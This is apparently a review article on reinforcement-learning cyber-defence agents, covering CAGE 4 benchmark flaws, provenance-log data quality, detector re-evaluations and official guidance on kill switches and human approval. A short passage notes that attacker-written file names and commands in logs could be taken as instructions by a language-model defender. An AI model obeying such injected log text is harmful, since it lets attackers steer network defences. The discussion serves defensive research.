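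The loss comes from a missing state variable, not a weak policy. When alerts show that a server is compromised, the agent should choose Restore if it is idle, but wait if it is already restoring that server. The alerts are the same in both cases, a problem known as state aliasing, so a policy that acts only on the current observation can't learn to tell them apart. The busy flag distinguishes the two cases without any change to the policy's weights.

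The flag contains no information about the attacker, and a real defender would normally know whether its own command had finished. Hicks and colleagues, who collected advice from a workshop of 25 specialists, warn against "magic" observations that no real tool could supply, such as a field stating that a machine is compromised. They also warn against leaving out what a human operator would know. The documented CAGE 4 observation does leave out such information, although an agent with memory could reconstruct the flag from its last command and the number of steps since then.

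The agent must be able to act on the flag as well as receive it. Rice and colleagues cite a language-model defender that received the flag but had no Sleep action. Its designers grouped 499 of its explanations from one episode by theme. In one group of 101 explanations, the agent wrote that it was still setting up a decoy but chose Analyse anyway.

Training without the check didn't solve the problem within 400 policy updates either. Versions of KEEP trained this way still ordered about 152 Restores per episode while busy. These runs had only a fifth of the training that KEEP seems to need, judging by its code, so longer runs might have reduced the number.

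### How the charge and the flag distort comparisons

H-MARL Expert scored 50.89 points better than KEEP in these tests. The penalty for Restore actions accounts for 40.3 of those points, because KEEP ordered about 77 Restores per episode and H-MARL Expert about 37. This breakdown doesn't explain why KEEP restores more often. A team that penalised Restores less could score the two defenders much closer together.

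The missing flag also misled Rice and colleagues. They had written a rule to stand in for a human supervisor. The rule used the attacker's location to order Restores on compromised machines, but at first it didn't account for whether agents were busy. Against the more damaging attacker described earlier, the simulator carried out 60.5% of the rule's orders to KEEP's agents but only 35.8% of those to H-MARL Expert's.

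The rule initially helped H-MARL Expert less than KEEP, mostly because H-MARL Expert's agents were busy more often. It appeared to recover 48.7% of the extra damage this attacker did to KEEP's network and only 14.0% for H-MARL Expert, which suggested that a hierarchical defender was harder to supervise. When the rule waited for agents to become idle, the figures rose to 67.3% and 58.7%.

### The same agent gets different scores

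The CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes the random numbers for the network but not those a PPO agent uses to pick its actions, so the same agent can get different scores on the same 100 episodes.

Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on one set of 100 episodes. When they repeated an episode, its score varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The standard deviation between episodes, after removing this effect, was only 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from the policy's own random choices is therefore

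59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 88.9%.

This share includes all the later effects of a different choice, such as the attacker taking another route. Its confidence interval is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, and the share falls to 72.0% when the five most variable episodes are excluded.

The total variance is about 3,969, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of √3,969 / √100 ≈ 6.3 points. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65. If their scores are as noisy as KEEP's, the gap has a standard error of 6.3 × √2 ≈ 8.9 points, and the order of the two teams could easily be due to chance. It would take about 1,500 episodes per team for a gap of that size to equal two standard errors. The CAGE 2 leaderboard used 1,000 episodes for each test condition and gave confidence intervals, but the CAGE 4 leaderboard gives only one average per team.

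Two of the four KEEP runs differed by 14.9 points, even though they used the same agent and episodes. Noise of this kind is much too small to explain the 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

Evaluators could remove the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, but that changes its behaviour. KEEP's score then falls to −552.22, a penalty almost three times as large as when it samples its actions. Perhaps it gets stuck repeating a wrong action, as agents without memory can. The leaderboard doesn't show which of the two methods each entry used.

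### Retraining gives a different agent

A published score usually comes from one trained agent, and retraining the same design with a different random seed can produce a much better or worse score. KEEP's training program made this variation hard to study because it didn't seed all of its random number generators and started every episode from the same network layout. It also trained the agent on only five of every 25 episodes it generated.

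Rice and colleagues kept the random numbers fixed and varied the layout, then trained KEEP from scratch three times for 2,000 updates. The released agent averaged −191.34 over its four runs.

| Training run | Score |
|---|---|
| First | −316.72 |
| Second | −218.71 |
| Third | −189.97 |

The scores span 126.7 points, about two and a half times the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Some of this spread may come from differences in learning speed, because the first and third agents were still improving when training stopped. Still, the third run shows that the method can match the published score.

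The effect of further training was just as unpredictable. When they continued training the released agent against a variant of the more damaging attacker, its average score against that attacker fell by 52 points with one random seed, rose by 70 with another and fell by 124 with a third.

A new method can therefore beat KEEP's published score by 40 points without being better. For example, the tree-search agent ACDZero has a published score of −150.03, compared with KEEP's −193.68. Tree search may well be responsible for the gap, but the gap is only a third of the spread in scores among the three retrained KEEP agents.

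### Tables that compare unlike things

Rice and colleagues also examined five sources of comparisons: the leaderboard and four 2026 papers that tested new defenders or attackers alongside KEEP or H-MARL. They checked whether each source gave the exact trained agent, the sampling method and spread of scores, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. None gave all of these.

Systems compared in the same table can differ in more than their design, as the results for HC-MARL, a hierarchical defender, show. HC-MARL has seven agents, while the standard challenge has five. The HC-MARL paper compares it with a version of H-MARL that scored −181.62, although the stronger H-MARL Expert had scored −129.53. HC-MARL also uses signs of compromise to filter which actions its agents can choose, and removing this filter lowered its score from −146.2 to −388.5. A reader could easily credit the hierarchy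 with an improvement that came from how the agents used their information.

Some tables also report what share of a defender's clean-up actions were justified. ACDZero's table gives 61% for KEEP and 71% for ACDZero but doesn't define a justified action. Rice and colleagues scored KEEP's Restores in two ways: 45.6% were justified if the attacker had to be on the machine just before the Restore finished, and 71.6% if an alert at any time since the last clean-up was enough.

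The second definition resembles the flags for earlier events that designers add to an agent's state, and those flags were weak evidence of compromise. In runs with the supervising rule against the standard attacker, a similar set of flags marked 38.0% of the defenders' machines at a typical step. The attacker was on 28.5% of the marked machines, compared with about 21% of all machines, and the flags missed almost half of the compromised machines. Ordinary users also trigger alerts in CAGE 4, and a flag stays on until the defender cleans the machine. A count of recent alerts, or the time since the last one, might work better.

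CAGE 2 also had faults. *CybORG++* reports that only some kinds of exploit reliably changed the reward, and that the defender's observation missed exploits much more often on some machines than on others. Claypoole and colleagues reran the official evaluation of two leading agents and got the same general pattern but different numbers. Bates and colleagues point out that an attacker can gain and lose control of a machine within one step without affecting the observation or the reward. Two defenders could therefore have the same score even if one let the attacker in far more often.

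### Eleven pitfalls in 66 papers

These problems are common in security research that uses deep reinforcement learning. For their February 2026 survey, McFadden and colleagues narrowed 1,603 papers to 66 that were influential or came from leading venues. Two reviewers checked each paper for eleven pitfalls in modelling, training, evaluation and deployment. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8.

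The average number of pitfalls per paper counts partial pitfalls as whole ones. Going by the published totals for each pitfall, a typical paper fully exhibited about three and partly exhibited almost three more. The most common, found in 71.2% of papers, was not showing clearly that training had continued until the policy stopped improving. Two thirds of papers did not adequately examine how results varied between training runs.

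The 40 papers that did not deal fully with partial observability make up 60.6% of the 66 surveyed. Half of them treated a task with hidden information as if the agent could see everything, and the other half dealt with it only in part. The reviewers initially agreed on this pitfall in 72.7% of papers, the lowest rate for any of the eleven pitfalls, so the exact 60.6% figure depends on judgement. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, and the survey excluded systems with several learning agents, such as those built for CAGE 4, so the percentages may not apply to the agents in the other comparisons here.

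The survey also includes the web-security experiment described at the start, in which separating merged states raised the share of vulnerabilities found from 75.2% to 85.3%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 59.4–90.9% for merged states and 76.7–94.0% for distinct ones. Since the test set has 32 vulnerabilities, the agent with distinct states found about three more on average. McFadden and colleagues call the improvement significant, but it is only slightly larger than its standard error. With results this variable, confirming a 10-point gain at two standard errors would take about 60 training runs per version instead of 20. The gain is plausible, and the runs with distinct states also varied only about half as much. But the agent was attacking web pages, so the experiment doesn't measure how much merged states would impair a network defender.

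### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether one state is better than another, researchers have to keep everything else the same, including the actions, the rules for when agents can use them, the attackers and the reward. One such rule, the busy check, accounted for 100 to 146 points on its own in CAGE 4. The comparison between DeepStage and the attack-graph agent varied both the actions and the reward.

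The researchers should also test an agent that chooses actions at random. Because this agent ignores its state, its score shows how much of the result comes from the actions alone. In an experiment on disguising malware, McFadden and colleagues found that random choices already performed well, so training accounted for only part of the trained agents' success.

Using the same random seeds for both agents makes the comparison reproducible and removes some of the noise. For KEEP, however, differences between test episodes account for only about 11% of the variance, so matching the episodes helps much less than adding training runs would. The scores of the three retrained KEEP agents have a standard deviation of about 67 points. If other agents vary as much, detecting a 50-point difference between two states at two standard errors would take about 15 training runs for each state. This estimate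 is rough because the standard deviation comes from only three runs. Testing each agent on more episodes would barely reduce the number of runs needed, since 100 episodes already bring the noise in one agent's score down to about 6 points. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and preferably 20 or 50.

Both agents also need the same amount of training, because the amount can change which one scores higher. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without its busy check on four pairs of seeds, then tested all the agents with the check on. The agents trained without it scored higher in all four pairs after 100 updates, by an average of 1,213 points, but lower in all four after 400 updates, by an average of 250.

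Equal budgets can also be hard to define. Both versions of KEEP trained for the same number of episodes, but the version that checks whether an agent is busy skips the busy steps, so it recorded about 350 decisions per episode while the other recorded 500. The check also changed which decision got credit for a reward, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from knowing when an agent was busy. Publishing the whole learning curve would at least let readers see whether the result depends on when training stopped.

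The two states may also need different training settings. McFadden and colleagues changed one PPO setting at a time in MiniCAGE and trained 20 agents for each version. After 2.5 million steps, the four versions had very different scores, and two were still improving. Settings chosen for a short list of alerts could put an agent with a large graph at a disadvantage, so each agent should get the same amount of tuning.

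Rice and colleagues ask researchers who publish CAGE 4 scores to identify the exact trained agent, the attacker, the scenario and the scoring rule, and to explain how they sampled actions and measured the spread of scores. Researchers should also count the actions an agent ordered separately from those the simulator carried out. To compare two state designs, they would also need to list everything each agent receives, including anything its added code reads directly from the simulator.

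## Can the richer state be collected and relied on in a real network?

A simulator can give an agent any field its designers choose. On a real network, sensors have to record that information, and software has to turn the records into the agent's state before the attacker takes the next step. A provenance graph needs many more records than a list of alerts, and any errors in them carry over into the graph.

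### How much data, and how late?

OpTC, a dataset from a 2019 DARPA exercise, gives an idea of the volume. *vCause* (2026), a paper on auditing such records in the cloud, counts over 17 billion events in OpTC from 1,000 machines in six days. That is about 33 events per second on each machine, or nearly 10,000 in one of DeepStage's 300-second windows. At this rate, the 13 machines in the small office would add about 128,000 events to every graph.

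The rate is approximate because descriptions of the dataset differ. fkie-cad's catalogue entry, *OpTC*, lists data for only 500 of the machines, which would produce about 8.5 billion events at the same rate. *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC* (Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud, 2025) reports nine days of activity instead of six.

Storing the records is feasible. fkie-cad's *DEDALE* describes a 2025 dataset with 700 GB of host logs from 55 machines over 28 days, or about 450 MB per machine per day. At that rate, the office would need about 6 GB a day, so one ordinary hard drive could hold a year of logs. Searching them is harder if the intruder may have been inside for months, as some agencies had to assume after the SolarWinds attack. A month of the office's records would contain about 1.1 billion events, and the agent might need to find a single password theft among them.

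Against a fast attacker, the delay matters more than the volume. Rice and colleagues write that an intrusion moves across machines in minutes. In the DeepFaith example, the attacker used a stolen password 47 seconds after taking it. There is about a 16% chance (47/300) that a five-minute window ends within that gap, in time for the agent to act before the login.

With 30-second windows, at least one would always end within the gap. But shorter windows split a chain of events across more graphs, so the agent depends more on its memory to connect the events. A designer could instead keep one graph and update it with every event, but would then have to decide which old events to delete.

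### Errors in the record

Majorczyk and colleagues found errors in OpTC that affect the links a provenance graph depends on. In one case, a process with ID 4772 ended at 23:15. Almost four hours later, Windows gave the same ID to a new process, which deleted a scheduled task. When the new process ended, the log attributed the event to the old one, so a graph built from the log would show the old process ending twice.

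About 40% of all processes had at least one error of this kind, although only 4.2% of events were wrong. Majorczyk and colleagues wrote a program to correct the errors. Its three passes took a month and still left errors in 28% of processes. An agent that acts every few minutes couldn't wait that long for corrected data.

The corrections hardly changed the scores of three intrusion detectors. On one machine, for example, the detector Flash had an F1 of 0.84 both before and after. These detectors may not depend much on exactly which process did what, or there may have been too few wrong events to affect the scores. The scrambled-graph agent proposed earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

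### How good are provenance detectors?

An agent that receives a provenance graph still needs a way to pick out the suspicious parts. Researchers have built many detectors for this and often report nearly perfect scores, but recent re-evaluations found much weaker performance.

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested four learned detectors on four DARPA datasets. They set every alarm threshold without using the test data. For comparison, they added an allowlist, which flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. The table gives the F1 scores for finding attack processes and the share of descriptive fields, such as commands and file paths, that are filled in for each dataset.

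| Dataset | Fields filled in | Allowlist | Best learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 24% | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| FiveDirections | 42% | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 53% | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 87% | 0.273 | 0.251 |

The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four datasets. It would be a poor defence on its own, because an attacker can use programs that are already on the machine. In the office, it might flag the program that the bookkeeper's attachment downloaded, but it would miss the attacker using a standard administration tool to log in to the file server.

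The learned detectors came closest on Theia, the dataset with the most complete records. The best there was Theseus, a graph-based model that Guerra and colleagues built for the study. With a lower alarm threshold, its F1 on Theia rose to 0.623, well above the allowlist's. A defender couldn't have chosen that threshold in advance, because finding it required the test results. Still, the result suggests that a detailed graph can help when the sensors record enough information to fill it. But in the FiveDirections dataset, only 3.1% of processes had a recorded command.

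Scoring rules explain some of the high published figures. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) re-examined 994 alarms from the detector ThreaTrace. Only seven were on nodes that ThreaTrace's own labels mark as part of the attack, a precision of 0.7%. But ThreaTrace's scoring counts an attack node as detected if there is an alarm within two steps of it. This turned the 994 alarms into 12,847 detections and 843 false alarms, for a reported precision of 93.8%.

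The choice of labels matters as much. When Majorczyk and colleagues replaced the labels Flash's developers had used for one OpTC machine with their own, Flash's measured precision rose from 0.14 to 0.99. The share of attack activity it found fell from 0.85 to 0.25, because the new labels marked much more activity as malicious.

Lateral movement detection, where causal links should be most useful, has a similar problem. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) compared how three detectors prepare the OpTC data. Only two include outside addresses, and only one appears to merge each machine's addresses into one node, so their published scores come from different graphs.

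Moon and colleagues also found that the code for four detectors used the test's attack labels to choose a trained model or threshold. They retested two of these, Orthrus and Velox, using the last saved version of each model instead of the one that did best on the test. Orthrus's score on Cadets fell from 0.53 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 means finding part of every attack without false alarms. On average, only seven of the 100 nodes it ranked most suspicious there were part of an attack.

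Velox uses a simpler model without a graph network. Moon and colleagues compared it with Orthrus after correcting a programming error in the released version of Velox that gave it information about each node's connections. Velox did worse than Orthrus on Cadets and better on Theia, so neither design was clearly ahead.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be too high for an agent that responds to each one. The figures of Majorczyk and colleagues imply about 2,400 new processes per machine per day in OpTC. At that rate, the office would have about 31,000 a day. On Theia, the allowlist flagged 0.24% of harmless processes and Theseus flagged 0.01%. With those error rates, the office would have about 75 false alarms a day with the allowlist and three with Theseus. An agent that isolated a machine after each alarm would disrupt the office every day, even if it used Theseus.

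Neither re-evaluation tested StageFinder, the program that gives DeepStage its stage belief. Guerra and colleagues excluded Engagement 5, the DARPA exercise used to fine-tune StageFinder, partly because they knew of no public audit of the errors and ambiguous labels in the exercise's data. StageFinder's high scores therefore need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

### When the attacker influences the record

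Much of the agent's state comes from machines that the attacker may control. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to stop a sensor or delete its records. Attackers can also hide without touching the sensors. *OMNISEC* (2025) cites experiments in which attackers evaded many anomaly detectors by imitating normal behaviour.

Extra activity can also use up a limited capacity to respond. Moon and colleagues replayed recorded data with a limit of ten alerts in a rolling period. In one case, earlier alerts had filled the quota, so the system dropped both alerts about the attack. Raising the limit recovered them. No attacker had caused the earlier alerts, but deliberately filling the quota would have the same effect.

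Automatic responses add another risk, because an attacker may be able to trigger them. Misleading activity could make the agent itself cause damage by locking the administrator's account or disconnecting the file server. A designer can limit how many disruptive actions the agent takes in an hour, and can require evidence from a second source, such as a network sensor, before the most harmful ones. The agent also needs to train with missing and misleading records, or it will learn to trust the records it receives completely.

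### Tests on real software and equipment

A few more projects have tested agents on real software. *Reinforcement Learning in action* (2026), by the research centre Tecnalia and partners, trained and tested agents on an emulated network that reproduces APT attacks on real systems. Both the PPO and DQN agents learned effective, well-timed responses. Training and testing in the same environment avoids the difficult transfer from a simulator, but the result doesn't show how the agents would perform on another network.

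The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, funded by the government's defence laboratory, had run twenty projects on mature concepts by August 2024. One of them put an agent on a physical testbed with sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. In a real attack on the testbed, the agent's responses were comparable to a human defender's. Its designers translated all alerts and measurements into a fixed set of criteria, rather than giving it raw logs, so that they could move the agent to other systems.

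In the programme's ship-control project, defenders protecting simulated propulsion and cooling systems developed winning strategies more than 95% of the time, even when they received only 75% of the alerts. The test with real ship hardware was still to come.

*The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE)* (2026) uses digital twins, which are emulated copies of a network that run real services. Its test networks include ones with 31 and 64 nodes. In one task, the agent has to decide when to intervene, and the hidden state is only whether an intrusion is under way. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives counts of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts. The researchers needed 21,000 samples, about a week of data, to estimate how these counts behave with and without an intrusion. The same counts can occur in both cases, so the agent has to combine counts from several periods to be confident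 which case it is in.

### An agent that needs six packet counts

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained a defender for an industrial network that controls two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office part of the network, breaks into one of three supervisory machines and uses it to tamper with a tank. The defender receives no process records at all. Every 30 seconds, it gets six packet counts from the network switch:

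- one for traffic between the subnets
- one for each supervisory machine's traffic with the office network
- one for each tank controller's traffic with the supervisory machines.

The agent uses these counts to estimate how far the attacker has got on each machine and whether each tank is still working normally. The full model has 7,500 possible states, which a particle filter tracks with 500 samples. The policy receives separate probabilities for each machine, each tank and the attacker's last action, which is 34 numbers instead of 7,500. These probabilities show how uncertain the estimate is, unlike the single random particle in Le and Stadler's CAGE 2 agent.

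The main difficulty was measuring how the packet counts depend on the true state. Le and Stadler estimate that a full model would need about 100 million measurements, which would take 95 years at one every 30 seconds. They instead collected 40,000 in two weeks and assumed that the counts depend only on the attacker's current action. A provenance graph has far more possible values than six counts, so measuring its probabilities this way would be infeasible.

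Training took about an hour in a simulator. Le and Stadler then tested the agents on an emulated network, with 20 episodes against each of three attackers. The agent with the filter did almost as well as a policy trained with access to the true state, and better than agents that received only recent counts. Of those agents, the one given four periods of counts tended to do worse than the one given a single period, because the extra counts made the input larger without adding enough useful information.

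Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that this filter, like the CAGE 2 filters, relies on a model of the attacker. Le and Stadler trained and tested against the same three attackers and did not study other networks or attack types. They also left safety constraints for future work, although resetting a machine can interrupt the industrial process.

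The available actions also explain why so little information was enough. A reset reboots the machine, changes its network address and renews its credentials, so a password stolen for that machine stops working whether or not the agent knew about the theft. Rebuilding Workstation 4 in the office does not change the administrator's password, so the agent there has to know that the password was stolen.

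### Language models that read the logs

A language model can read logs as text, so its designers don't have to convert every event into a fixed list of numbers. It can also use general knowledge, such as what an unfamiliar command does. The main obstacle is the volume of data. Language models process text in units called tokens. If each event took 200 tokens, one machine would produce about two million tokens every five minutes.

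Most designs therefore reduce the logs first. *OCR-APT* (2025) uses a graph-based detector to find suspicious groups of events, and language models then turn them into an account of the attack. Its tests covered three datasets with more than 80 million events. The account depends on what the detector finds, and Moon and colleagues got very uneven results from the detector. Its 13 most suspicious nodes covered every attack on the host Cadets, but covering every attack on another host, ClearScope, took more than 20,000 nodes. The detector's training had also used information about the attacks, which should have made the task easier.

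*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) presents a test that includes 26 scenarios from OpTC, 16 with attacks and ten without. Five of the harmless scenarios are events that Velox had wrongly flagged, so the model has to recognise false alarms. These excerpts last 20 seconds, or about 650 events at the average rate for one machine. A model could do well on them and still fail to connect a theft with a login a week later.

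These tests measure detection and explanation, but a trained policy chooses responses, so the scores can't show which would defend a network better. A direct comparison would give both the same observations, actions and attackers, and would measure the time each takes to decide. CAGE 4 could be used for this if both agents could observe when they were busy and could choose to wait.

Logs also contain text that attackers can choose, such as file names and commands. A language model that reads the logs may mistake this text for instructions. A policy that receives only numbers doesn't have this weakness, but an attacker may still influence the numbers.

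### Deployment and official advice

Automatic response is already common through playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or rebuild a machine when a known warning sign appears. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy was learned through reinforcement learning. Almost all the evidence for such policies comes from simulators and small testbeds.

Governments nevertheless want faster automated defence. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) plans a national system of AI agents because attackers could soon move at machine speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the system's requirements include AI reliable and explainable enough for production use.

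The NCSC's advice for current systems is more cautious. In September 2026, its *One does not simply defend agentically* warned that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. Joint guidance from the NCSC and its international partners, summarised in New Business, recommends starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks. Isolating a file server is not low-risk, so under this advice an agent might begin by collecting evidence or suggesting responses.

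*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's interim guidance from August, under which organisations should decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing technical controls. An agent can suggest actions for a person to carry out, act with a person's approval or act alone. More freedom requires stronger controls, including a kill switch, and organisations should not rely on safety features built into the AI model. In network defence, waiting for approval also delays the response. If a person needs ten minutes to approve it, an attacker who moves after 47 seconds will already be on the next machine.

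The US Army wants agents that can act without this delay. Its pilot programme, Project Griffin, requires a master kill switch, an undo function and an automatic record of every action, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). The agents must also distinguish real threats from false alarms and keep token costs low.

An undo function can reconnect a workstation or unlock an account, but if the agent has rebuilt a server, it can't recover files that staff saved after the last clean backup. Designers could let the agent take reversible actions on its own and require approval for the rest.

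The agent also has to be trained for such interventions. In the simulators of Nyberg and colleagues, nobody can reverse a defence once it is on, so an agent trained there would never have seen a person undo its work and might repeat the action. A kill switch also has to work while the agent is carrying out an action, but CAGE 4 would discard an order given then.
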